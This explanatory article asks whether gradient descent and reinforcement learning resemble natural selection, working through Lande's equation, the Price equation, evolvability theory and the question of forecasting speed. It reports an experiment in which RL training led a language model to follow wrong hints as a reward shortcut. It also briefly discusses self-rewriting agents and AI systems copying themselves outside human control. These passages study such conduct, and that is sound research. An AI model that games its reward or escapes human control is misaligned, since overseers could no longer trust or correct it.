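# Is AI training like evolution, and how fast can trial and error improve capability?

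## What is being compared when AI training is likened to evolution?

Evolution by natural selection and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems both produce working designs that nobody planned in advance. In both, variants are tested, and the ones that do better shape the next round. Each round is an iteration. In evolution, an iteration is one generation, which takes about twenty minutes for a fast-growing bacterium and two decades or more for a human. A computer can complete one in seconds. Several assumptions underlie the argument that because AI training does the same sort of thing as evolution millions of times faster, AI should improve millions of times faster than evolution, which took billions of years to produce human intelligence.

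### Natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce better than others (differential success), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants leave different numbers of offspring. A variant's fitness is its expected number of offspring.

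Lewontin's principles allow inheritance through genes, culture or any other mechanism, as long as offspring resemble their parents. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Because the principles are so general, people can ask whether they also apply to things that are not alive.

One of Lewontin's examples is an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced new types, and one of them resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical in the tube, the resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. If we round the slower time to four minutes and start with 99 ordinary molecules and one resistant one, then four minutes later there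 are 198 ordinary molecules and 4 resistant ones, so the resistant share has gone from 1 to 2 percent. It reaches 7 percent after 12 minutes, 39 percent after 24, 56 percent after 28 and 91 percent after 40. The share grows because the resistant type is copied faster, not because any molecule changed in order to resist the chemical. Without the chemical, both types double every minute and their shares stay the same.

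The resistant share rises unevenly, by one percentage point in the first four minutes, 17 points between minutes 24 and 28, and 7 points in the last four. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the standard formula for the change in a variant's share over one generation, *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*), where *p* is the variant's share and *s* is its fitness advantage. Here *s* is 1, because the resistant type leaves twice as many copies in each four-minute interval. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when all or none of the molecules have the variant, so selection can change the share only while both types are present, and it uses up that variety as it proceeds. If no resistant molecule exists at the start, only a new copying error can produce one.

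Building an eye takes many rounds of improvement that build on each other, not just the spread of a single variant. Arthur shows how much this matters with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a lock has 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit the phrase. Keeping each correct letter once it turns up cuts the time to about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. Arthur's version accumulates improvements, but it falls outside Lewontin's principles because it uses one lock throughout, with no population and no reproduction.

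### How AI training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of them set the strength of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an image network's first layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and its deeper layers respond to faces or objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the parameters, without engineers writing them in by hand.

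Gradient descent is the usual way of making the adjustments. It starts with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a network has a single parameter *w* and its loss is (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 0 is −6. If each step is a tenth of the slope, *w* moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, approaching 3 in ever smaller steps. Real training does this for billions of parameters at once, usually with a random sample of the data at each step (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). Because the calculation gives the direction before each step, gradient descent does not have to try out a set of changes and discard most of them.

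Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, applies gradient descent to existing text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when the actual next token was given a low probability. Because the text always supplies the right answer, the model doesn't have to find it by trial and error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

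In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes after pretraining, the model has to find successful behaviour by trial and error. Each trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one complete attempt at a task. During a trial, the model chooses its actions or answers according to its policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives them. The attempt receives a score at the end, called the reward, which may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Training then makes rewarded behaviour more likely and unrewarded behaviour less likely.

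*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a small run that shows what one step of RL involves. At each step, a language model with half a billion parameters answered 16 arithmetic questions eight times each, and every correct answer earned a reward. The method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose that two of the eight answers are right and that a right answer earns 1. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Gradient descent then changes the parameters to make the better answers more probable, and the next step uses new questions. The run had 100 such updates, or 12,800 trials. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, none is better than average and the question contributes nothing to the update, because RL, like selection in the test tube of RNA,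 cannot favour a variant that never appears.

An evolutionary algorithm copies biology more directly. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, scores them and builds the next round from the best. The score is called "fitness". The candidates can be sets of network parameters, which the algorithm adjusts without using slopes, or computer programs. In some recent systems, an AI model proposes the alterations. Lo and Zhao (2026) cite two such systems in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code and pass the successful changes on to later versions.

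### The processes side by side

| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Heritable traits across a population | The parameters of one network, from step to step | Answers or actions that one model samples from its policy | Programs or parameter sets in a population |
| What tests it | Survival and reproduction in an environment | Error in predicting the next token | Reward at the end of a trial | A score that the designers choose |
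| What is inherited | Mainly genes | All the parameters, after the update | All the parameters, after the update | The code or parameters of the candidates that survive |
| Direction of change: computed or guessed? | Guessed: mutations arise whether or not they help | Computed from the slope of the loss | Both: the model guesses answers, then computes the parameter change | Guessed, at random or by an AI model |
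| How long a cycle takes | Minutes to decades | Typically seconds | Seconds to hours, depending on the trial | As long as scoring takes, from under a second to hours |

Evolution and pretraining differ most in how directed their changes are. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection mostly removes the harmful ones. Pretraining doesn't produce a comparable set of failed changes to discard. RL falls between the two, so it resembles evolution more closely than pretraining does, at least in this respect.

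Inheritance also differs. An animal that learns to open a nut does not give birth to young that already know how, whereas a network carries everything it has gained into the next training step. Lo and Zhao call this second kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian theory that organisms pass on what they acquire in life.

Some writers instead compare whole AI systems to organisms. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish human-controlled "breeding" of such systems from an "ecosystem" in which they copy themselves, with heritable differences, outside human control. This comparison is about how AI systems might spread through the world, which could happen regardless of how they were trained.

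### Three separate claims

The argument that likens AI training to evolution conflates three claims: that training is the same kind of process as evolution, that a shorter cycle gives proportionally faster progress, and that gains make further gains easier.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, and that learning within a human lifetime corresponds to what a trained model picks up from its prompt. Other writers dispute this pairing. Arthur similarly argues that gradient descent counts as "cumulative selection", a broader category than Lewontin's, because the parameters vary, poor settings change faster than good ones, and each state resembles the last. Arthur raises the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that selective breeding is also biased. This only partly answers the objection,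 because a breeder chooses which animals mate but does not work out which mutation would help, and gradient descent comes much closer to doing so. There are also exact mathematical links. For example, *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a strict limit in which one evolutionary algorithm becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent.

Whether AI training is like evolution determines what counts as evidence for forecasts. If the two are alike, biologists' measurements of how selection slows down, or of how it changes traits that were not selected for, are relevant to AI. Otherwise, the billions of years that evolution took are a poor guide to how long training must take.

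Running the same training on chips that are twice as fast produces the same model in half the time. The contested claim is that a thousand times as many iterations in a year bring a thousand times the progress. This requires every iteration to gain as much as the one before, and as much as an iteration of the slower process it replaces. The first condition fails in the RNA example, where the cycle length stayed the same while the gain per cycle rose from one point to 17 and then fell to 7.

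Lo and Zhao's model shows how much the second condition matters. They simulate a population whose environment has changed, and count the generations until its shortfall in growth drops to one percent of the starting value. This takes 223 generations if inherited learning closes one percent of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation, 22 if it closes 10 percent, and two if it closes 90 percent. Adding more variants per generation has diminishing returns. In a case where no variant can close more than half the gap, it takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. The model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, which real trial and error does not guarantee, so these figures are not estimates for AI. But they do show that one cannot infer much about the speed of improvement from the length of a cycle without knowing how much each cycle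 achieves.

Calendar time can also mislead forecasters when many AI agents work at once, because they may attribute to the agents' speed a result that came partly from their number. Lo and Zhao recount that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents working at once had reached it in about 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

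The feedback claim goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that intelligent machines could design better ones. It requires improvements that make a system better at finding further improvements, and fast improvement alone does not show this. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning and search speed up adaptation even though the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant and the amount of search all stay fixed from one generation to the next. Lo and Zhao leave feedback to future work. Similarly, finding a program that sorts data faster does not by itself make a system better at finding programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more direct test, because it improves the agent that writes the next change.

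Any of these claims can hold without the other two. The RNA in the tube undergoes natural selection in the strict sense, but once the resistant type has taken over, faster copying brings no further progress unless a new variant appears. A person trying keys on a large ring will open the door in half the time by working twice as fast, though nothing is inherited. Engineers use today's computers to design better chips for future computers, which is feedback, but the cycle takes years and the designs are deliberate.

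A hypothetical example shows how far off a forecast can be if it confuses them. Suppose a system starts at a capability of 100 and its first iteration adds 1. If every later iteration also adds 1, the system reaches 200 after 100 iterations and 1,100 after 1,000. If each iteration adds 1% of the current level, it reaches 270 and then about 2.1 million. If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, it reaches 163 and then just under its limit of 200. Fitting 1,000 iterations into a year instead of 100 therefore adds 900 points in the steady case, about two million with feedback, and 37 when gains shrink.

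## Is gradient descent mathematically a form of natural selection?

Gradient descent is mathematically a form of natural selection under restrictive conditions. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have derived rules for mutation and selection that match gradient descent term by term. The two processes move in the same direction on average, but the number of trials used for each step can differ enormously. The match fails when there is no fixed quantity for selection to increase.

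### Lande's equation

One of these rules concerns traits such as height or tooth length, which vary continuously and depend on many genes. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived an equation for the change in a population's average trait over one generation:

Δ*z̄* = *h*²*σ*² × (slope of ln *W̄* with respect to *z̄*)

Here *z̄* is the average trait, *W̄* is the average fitness, and *σ*² is the trait's variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. The heritability *h*² is the fraction of the selected parents' difference from the average that their offspring inherit. If tooth length has a variance of 4 and a heritability of 0.5, and the slope is 0.1, the average grows by 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2 units in a generation. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number, the learning rate. In Lande's equation the multiplier is the heritable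 variance, and without it the average trait doesn't change. Lande notes the similarity to an older formula by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which a gene variant's frequency changes in proportion to the slope of average fitness.

A population can follow the slope without any organism calculating it. Breeders already knew that selection shifts a trait's average in the next generation by *h*² times the gap between the selected parents' average and their whole generation's. Lande showed that this gap equals *σ*² times the slope if the trait follows a bell curve. Shifting a bell curve slightly to the right gives more weight to individuals above the average and less to those below, in proportion to their distance from it. The resulting change in mean fitness, which the slope measures, therefore depends on how strongly fitness is associated with distance above or below the average, and so does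 the gap.

Lande's derivation assumes an infinite population, a trait variance that does not depend on the trait's average, and a fixed fitness for each value of the trait. With several traits, a table of variances and covariances replaces the single variance, so selection on one trait also changes traits correlated with it. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits in the wild often fail to evolve, or evolve in the opposite direction from the one predicted, because of correlations with traits that nobody measured.

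Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the pattern to many other algorithms. Frank starts from the Price equation, an identity for changes in averages, and writes every update as a force (usually a slope) times a scaling factor, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. The scaling factor is the population's covariance for natural selection and the inverse of the curvature for Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly. But Frank presents this law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that gradient descent and natural selection both fit it is weak evidence of a deeper likeness. *Direct From Darwin* makes the related objection that sorting an algorithm into these parts does not identify a form of reproduction or a fitness landscape that would produce it.

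### Mutating a neural network

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) starts with a procedure that trains a neural network without calculating a slope. The procedure changes every parameter at once by adding small random numbers drawn from a bell curve of width *σ*, then compares the loss before and after. If the loss falls, the mutated network replaces the original. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the mutated network still replaces the original with probability e<sup>−*β*Δ*U*</sup>, so a larger *β* makes accepting a worse network less likely.

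As the mutations become very small, the network's average path becomes that of gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, and any single run follows this path with random jitter. Mutations point in all directions equally often, but the test rejects more of those that raise the loss, so the accepted ones lower it on average. In the strictest version, which accepts a mutant only if the loss does not rise, the network still moves down the slope on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

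Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 90 parameters and a deeper one with 7,489, both trained to reproduce a sine wave. Under the strict test, averaging 1,000 runs of the small network and 100 of the deep one gave nearly the same parameters as gradient descent. Under a more lenient test, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although their average still followed it. Training one network this way produces a single run, so its random deviations are not averaged out.

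The procedure uses one network and one mutant at a time, so there is no population. *Direct From Darwin* also objects that the acceptance rule comes from physics, where *β* stands for inverse temperature, and has no counterpart in population genetics. These differences limit what biologists can learn from the result, but they don't affect the finding that blind mutation plus a test can do what gradient descent does.

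### Starting from population genetics

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a biological model, the Gillespie–Orr mutational landscape. In the paper's version, each organism has one copy of its genome, selection is strong compared with chance, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arrives. The population then behaves like a single genome that tries one change at a time. The paper's algorithm applies this to a neural network by making random changes to the parameters, scoring each changed version separately and keeping the best.

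They prove that the algorithm's step converges to the step of stochastic gradient descent as the number of versions tried goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, provided that the loss surface is smooth and not flat. Up close, such a surface looks like a tilted plane, where the best of infinitely many points within a fixed distance lies straight down the slope. One step of the algorithm represents all the generations that a mutation needs to take over a population, so the proof does not show that evolution and gradient descent take the same amount of time.

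*Direct From Darwin* covers more of the methods that AI developers use. Its derivation assumes asexual reproduction, blind mutation with a fixed variance *μ*², and fitness that does not depend on the rest of the population. It also assumes that the genomes in a lineage are similar enough that the fitness landscape barely curves between them. Under these conditions, a lineage's average genome moves by the variance within the lineage times the slope of log fitness, much as in Lande's equation.

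For example, suppose a population descends from one individual. The founder has no variance for selection to act on, so the average genome of its offspring stays the same. Mutation gives those offspring a variance of *μ*², so selection moves the next generation's average by *μ*² times the slope. That generation has a variance of 2*μ*², so the following step is twice as long if the slope is unchanged.

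The variance would eventually grow too large for the approximation, so the derivation follows a random part of the lineage at each generation. This random choice shifts the average, a change known as genetic drift. The variance of this shift must equal *μ*² minus any growth in the tracked group's variance. With noise of exactly this size, stochastic gradient descent and many approximations of Newton's method simulate an evolving lineage. Under the same rule, the learning rate can't rise faster than mutation supplies new variance.

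Adam, perhaps the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, does not match natural selection. It keeps a running average of past slopes and keeps moving in that direction even where the current slope is zero. Populations cannot do this. Lande had already noted that a population with constant fitnesses has no inertia and does not overshoot a peak. *Direct From Darwin* therefore modifies Adam so that past slopes can only amplify a step that current selection is already causing. The modified version still climbs a narrow, curved ridge in a standard two-parameter test, where plain noisy gradient ascent makes little progress.

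The derivation treats the total population as continuous, so every possible pattern of mutations occurs somewhere in it. It shows that some lineage in such a population would follow an optimiser's path, but a real population may be far too small to contain that lineage.

### What guessing costs

Evolution strategies (ES) use random guesses to estimate the slope. They add noise to a model's parameters, score each noisy copy and move towards the better ones. Let *θ* be the parameters, *F* the score, *σ* the size of the noise and *ε* a list of independent random numbers, one per parameter, with mean 0 and variance 1. If *σ* is small, a copy's score is approximately

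*F*(*θ* + *σε*) ≈ *F*(*θ*) + *σ*(*g* · *ε*)

where *g* is the true slope and *g* · *ε* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Now multiply both sides by *ε*/*σ* and average over many copies. The term with *F*(*θ*) vanishes, because the noise is positive as often as it is negative. In the other term, products of noise in different parameters also average to zero, while each squared entry averages to 1. Only *g* remains:

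*g* ≈ average of *F*(*θ* + *σε*) × *ε*/*σ*

With larger noise, the formula gives the slope of a smoothed landscape, where the height at each point is the average score of the copies scattered around it. This is Lande's calculation with a bell curve of noisy copies instead of tooth lengths.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its score rises by 2 per unit of the first and falls by 1 per unit of the second, so the true slope is (2, −1). With *σ* = 0.1, a copy with noise (1, 0.5) scores 0.15 more than the original, and a copy with noise (−0.5, 1) scores 0.2 less. Putting these differences into the formula gives the estimates (1.5, 0.75) and (1, −2). Neither points along the true slope, but their average, (1.25, −0.625), does so exactly. This took two guesses at right angles to each other, as many guesses as the model has parameters.

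With *d* parameters, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√*d* in size (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, the cosine is the first entry of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and each entry is typically about 1/√*d* in size. That is 0.1 for a hundred parameters and 0.00003 for a billion. Rejecting the guesses that make things worse gets the cosine's sign right but doesn't change its size.

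If the loss is a bowl that curves equally in all directions, the best possible move along one random direction removes on average 1/*d* of the loss, where *d* is the number of parameters. One well-sized step along the gradient removes all of it. Averaging *n* random guesses at the gradient raises the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient to about √(*n*/(*n* + *d*)), because the parts along the gradient add up while the sideways parts partly cancel. For a billion parameters, 10,000 guesses give a cosine of 0.003, and a billion guesses give 0.7. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating slopes, finds all billion of them with roughly the computation needed to run the network a few times.

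Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For 30 degrees, the chance is one in six with two parameters and about one in 10<sup>31</sup> with a hundred. Yet they trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits by trying only 20 random changes per step. It reached over 60 percent accuracy after 800 steps, where guessing would score about 10 percent.

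They attribute this to the many directions that lower the loss without being the steepest. The direction of stochastic gradient descent also varies with the batch of data. The updates they calculated from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart. About half of all random changes improved an untrained network, but every change they tried on a fully trained one made it worse, so guessing becomes less productive as the network improves.

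Kucharavy and colleagues also argue against averaging guesses, as ES does, because the helpful directions they found were at right angles to each other. But with thousands of parameters, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, even if both point slightly downhill. An average keeps the downhill part and cancels much of the rest, so the right angles aren't a reason to avoid averaging.

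The effective number of dimensions may also be far smaller than the number of parameters. If the loss changes along only 1,000 directions, the number of guesses needed depends on those 1,000, because moves along the others do no harm. This may partly explain why ES can improve language models with billions of parameters.

### Which problems selection can solve

Valiant (2006), in *Evolvability*, asks which problems selection can solve in a realistic time. In his model, an organism is a circuit that answers yes or no to each combination of *n* conditions in its environment. Its performance is the share of its answers that agree with an ideal circuit's minus the share that disagree, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In each generation, a limited number of mutants each face a limited number of situations. If any mutants perform detectably better than the current organism, one of them takes over. Otherwise,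 a neutral mutant, one that performs about the same, takes over.

A class of problems is "evolvable" if this process reaches almost perfect performance from any starting circuit, using numbers of mutants, situations and generations that grow only polynomially with *n* (like *n*²) rather than exponentially (like 2<sup>*n*</sup>).

Suppose the ideal answer is yes when it is both warm and wet, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. A circuit that always answers yes scores −0.5. Adding a check for warmth raises the score to 0.5, and adding a check for wetness raises it to 1. Each correct check raises the score by itself, and Valiant proves that rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

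Under a parity rule, by contrast, the ideal answer is yes when an odd number of the conditions in a particular subset hold. A parity circuit that uses the wrong subset scores exactly 0, even if it is wrong about only one condition, so selection cannot favor subsets that are closer to the right one. With 50 conditions there are about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets. Valiant proves that parity is not evolvable, although a learner that can inspect individual examples can find the right subset by solving simultaneous equations.

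In 2008, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman identified exactly which classes of problems are evolvable. According to his theorem, as *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states it, a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can solve it with "correlational statistical queries". *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) defines these as queries in which the learner proposes a function and finds out only roughly how well it correlates with the right answers, on average over all cases. The 2010 paper also proves that the theorem still holds when the ideal circuit slowly changes. Feldman and Valiant accordingly describe evolution as "a constrained form of computational learning".

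Gradient descent often faces the same constraint. With squared-error loss, one part of the slope doesn't depend on the right answers. The other part is the average, over examples, of the right answer multiplied by a known function, which is a correlational query. So gradient descent can't learn parity either if it averages over many examples and uses only an approximate slope. It would avoid this limit if it used exact slopes from individual examples.

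Feldman's theorem treats two methods as equally capable if the resources they need differ only polynomially. This holds even if one needs *d* times as many trials as the other and *d* is a billion. Selection can therefore solve the same problems as a more direct method and still be far too slow to replace it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivations that lead to gradient descent require small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues note that somewhat larger mutations can still train a network but no longer follow gradient descent, and that very large ones do not train it in any practical amount of time. When an evolutionary algorithm rewrites a line of a computer program, there is often no smaller version of the change, so there is no gradient to follow. But a large mutation can reach solutions that small steps would never reach if each step had to reduce the error.

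Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, breaks up successful combinations. Suppose each organism has one copy of every gene, and variants of two unlinked genes help only when they occur together. If a carrier of both variants mates with a carrier of neither, only a quarter of their offspring inherit both. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* explains that gene variants persist across generations but whole genotypes do not. Gradient descent passes on the entire set of parameters. Lande's equation can still apply to sexual populations if each trait depends on very many genes with small effects, but the derivation in *Direct From Darwin* does not apply to them because it requires genomes to be inherited whole.

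Chance affects evolution in any finite population. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that kills the deer carrying a useful new mutation for digesting grass. Such chance effects, called genetic drift, resemble the noise in stochastic gradient descent, but they come from which individuals happen to reproduce rather than which data happen to be in a batch. Lande calculated that drift could plausibly have changed the teeth of some fossil mammals as fast as the record shows, even in very large populations. A trend in the fossil record therefore doesn't prove that a population was climbing a fitness slope.

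Random variation also lets populations cross flat regions of a fitness landscape, where gradient descent would stop. *Direct From Darwin* describes a maze where fitness is the same everywhere except at the deadly walls and beyond the exit. Noise-free gradient descent would never leave its starting point in a corridor, because the slope there is zero. Mutation keeps spreading a population along the corridors until some members get out.

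### Does natural selection maximise anything?

One objection to the comparison is that training has a goal and natural selection does not. The objection is weak if "goal" means an intention, because gradient descent has no intentions either. Engineers choose the loss, but the calculation would be the same if the loss had arisen by accident. The objection is stronger if "goal" means a mathematical function to optimize, which gradient descent requires. Natural selection has such a function, average fitness, if each variant's fitness stays the same while the population changes, but it may not if a variant's fitness depends on how common the others are.

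*How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) describes a case in which selection lowers average fitness. Suppose, for example, that type B always leaves 6 offspring, while type A leaves 10 when it is very rare and 5 when it makes up the whole population, falling steadily in between. A starts out rare and spreads because it leaves more offspring than B. When it makes up 40 percent of the population, it leaves 8 offspring, and the average has risen from about 6 to 6.8. Selection still favours A, so it keeps spreading until it reaches 80 percent, where both types leave 6 offspring and the average has fallen back to 6.

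Lande's equation for such cases adds a term for how each individual's fitness changes as the population's average trait changes. This term can be zero, for instance when any two competitors harm each other equally, and then the population climbs as before. It can also outweigh the slope. If larger animals win contests for food or mates, each gains by being larger than its rivals, and the population can evolve past the size that gives the highest average fitness. Lande notes that in extreme cases this can end in extinction.

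The replicator equation is a standard model of how the shares of different types in a population change. Baez (2022) points out in *Information Theory in Population Dynamics* that under this equation, the shares may not converge when fitness depends on which other types are present. For example, if three types beat each other as in rock–paper–scissors, each type's success helps the type that beats it, and the shares can cycle indefinitely.

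Some AI training has the same property. When a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, its opponents improve along with it. It may become much stronger while still winning half its games, or cycle between strategies that beat one another. Gradient descent can still calculate a slope at every step, even when the steps together don't raise any fixed score. In pretraining, however, the text doesn't change in response to the network, so the loss remains a fixed function of the parameters.

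## Does reinforcement learning spread behaviours the way selection spreads traits?

Reinforcement learning spreads behaviours much as selection spreads traits, because a model samples many answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. If we treat all the answers a model might give as a population, with each answer's probability as its share, the equation biologists use to account for changes in an average trait applies exactly. The standard equation for how fast a type spreads applies exactly to one form of reinforcement learning, but only roughly to the forms developers mostly use, which favour common behaviours over rare ones more than natural selection does.

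### The Price equation for a policy update

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an identity that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Soubki and colleagues derive the same identity for one update of a language model. Let *P*(*x*, *a*) be the probability that question *x* comes up and the model gives answer *a*. Let *s*(*x*, *a*) score how strongly that answer shows some trait, such as a confident tone. The trait's level *T* is the average of *s* weighted by *P*.

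An update changes each probability from *P* to *P*′. The ratio *ω* = *P*′/*P* plays the role of fitness, so an answer with an *ω* of 2 has become twice as common. The average of *ω* is always 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update. If the score may change as well, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*, the new trait level is

*T*′ = Σ *P*′(*s* + Δ*s*) = Σ *Pω*(*s* + Δ*s*) = E[*ωs*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

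where E stands for an average over the answers of the model before the update. Subtracting the old level, E[*s*], leaves E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*]. Since E[*ω*] = 1, the first two terms equal E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*], which is the definition of a covariance. The result is the Price equation:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers are right and confident, 10 percent right and cautious, 20 percent wrong and confident, and 40 percent wrong and cautious. An update then multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.3 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of confident answers rises from 50 percent to 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 55 percent. The reward does not depend on tone, but confidence rises because three quarters of the right answers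 were confident, compared with a third of the wrong ones.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to what happened when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

The second term, E[*ω*Δ*s*], is the transmission term, which in biology covers how offspring differ from their parents. In the earlier example of Lande's equation, the selected parents' teeth were 0.4 units longer than average but the next generation's were only 0.2 units longer, so selection contributed +0.4 and transmission −0.2. For any trait readable from an answer's text, transmission is zero, because a confident sentence is just as confident whichever version of the model produces it. The term matters for traits inside the network, since the same text may come from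 different internal activity after an update.

The Price equation holds for any process that changes probabilities, as does Frank's law, which builds on it. That RL satisfies the equation is therefore poor evidence that RL is especially like evolution. The equation is useful for working out how much of a change in behaviour came from answers gaining or losing probability, but it can't be used to predict the change, because *ω* is known only after the update.

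### Models that learned to follow wrong hints

The small arithmetic run described earlier was part of Soubki and colleagues' test of hitchhiking on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open language model. The sums were multiple-choice, and each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. Agreeing with the suggestion earned no reward in itself. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run, and another set of runs had no suggestions.

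The researchers measured how much the models relied on hints by testing them on 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. They calculated how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong answer. By the end of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time. The researchers also used sampled answers and the Price equation to estimate the total change, and the estimate came within 0.033 of the change they measured directly.

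The number of answer options probably explains where the results divide. The example question has four, so a model that cannot do the sum earns reward a quarter of the time by guessing. Following hints that are right half the time doubles that rate, but following hints that are right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. Once a model follows every hint, its eight answers to a question all earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes it to learn arithmetic.

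This makes the experiment a somewhat odd case of hitchhiking. A fox's floppy ears did nothing to make it tame, whereas following the hints was a shortcut that raised a model's reward during training but failed on the test questions. The behaviour still fits Soubki and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the reward does not explicitly target the trait. But a hitchhiker that contributes nothing to reward would be more worrying.

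A simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each shows how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that has no effect on reward. Each answer has a hidden quality, which determines its chance of earning reward, and may also carry the trait. The trait spreads when better answers carry it more often and declines when worse answers do. If no answer carries it, it cannot spread, however strongly it would have correlated with quality.

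In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters for 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's internal activity into separate features, and tracked 15 of them. Features that went with right answers at the start generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers became less active. Most of this happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterwards. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98. But the researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, which forces the transmission term to be zero, so we can infer little from this result about the usual case, where training changes every layer.

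Developers could subtract a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. But developers would first have to anticipate the trait and find a way to measure it.

### How fast a rare strategy spreads

Forecasting requires a rule for how an answer's reward affects its probability. The replicator equation is a simple one:

d*p<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *p<sub>i</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*)

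Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of type *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is its fitness or reward, and *r̄* is the average over all types. A type's share grows if the type does better than average, in proportion to how much better it does and how common it already is.

Suppose a model has a strategy that always earns a reward of 1 but is used with probability 0.01, while its other strategies earn 0.5 on average. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of the good strategy's probability to the combined probability of the others grows by a factor of e<sup>0.5*t*</sup>. The ratio starts at 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. After 10 time units it has grown 148-fold to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60. The probability is 0.11 after 5 units, 0.95 after 15 and more than 0.99 after 20. A strategy that starts at zero never appears, because its growth is proportional to its current probability.

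The Price equation also gives the speed at which average reward improves. If the trait is the reward itself, the selection term becomes the covariance of reward with itself, which is the variance of reward. In the example, the variance is about 0.0025 at the start and 0.0625 when the good strategy reaches a probability of one half, so the model improves 25 times as fast at that point. Improvement then slows as fewer bad answers remain.

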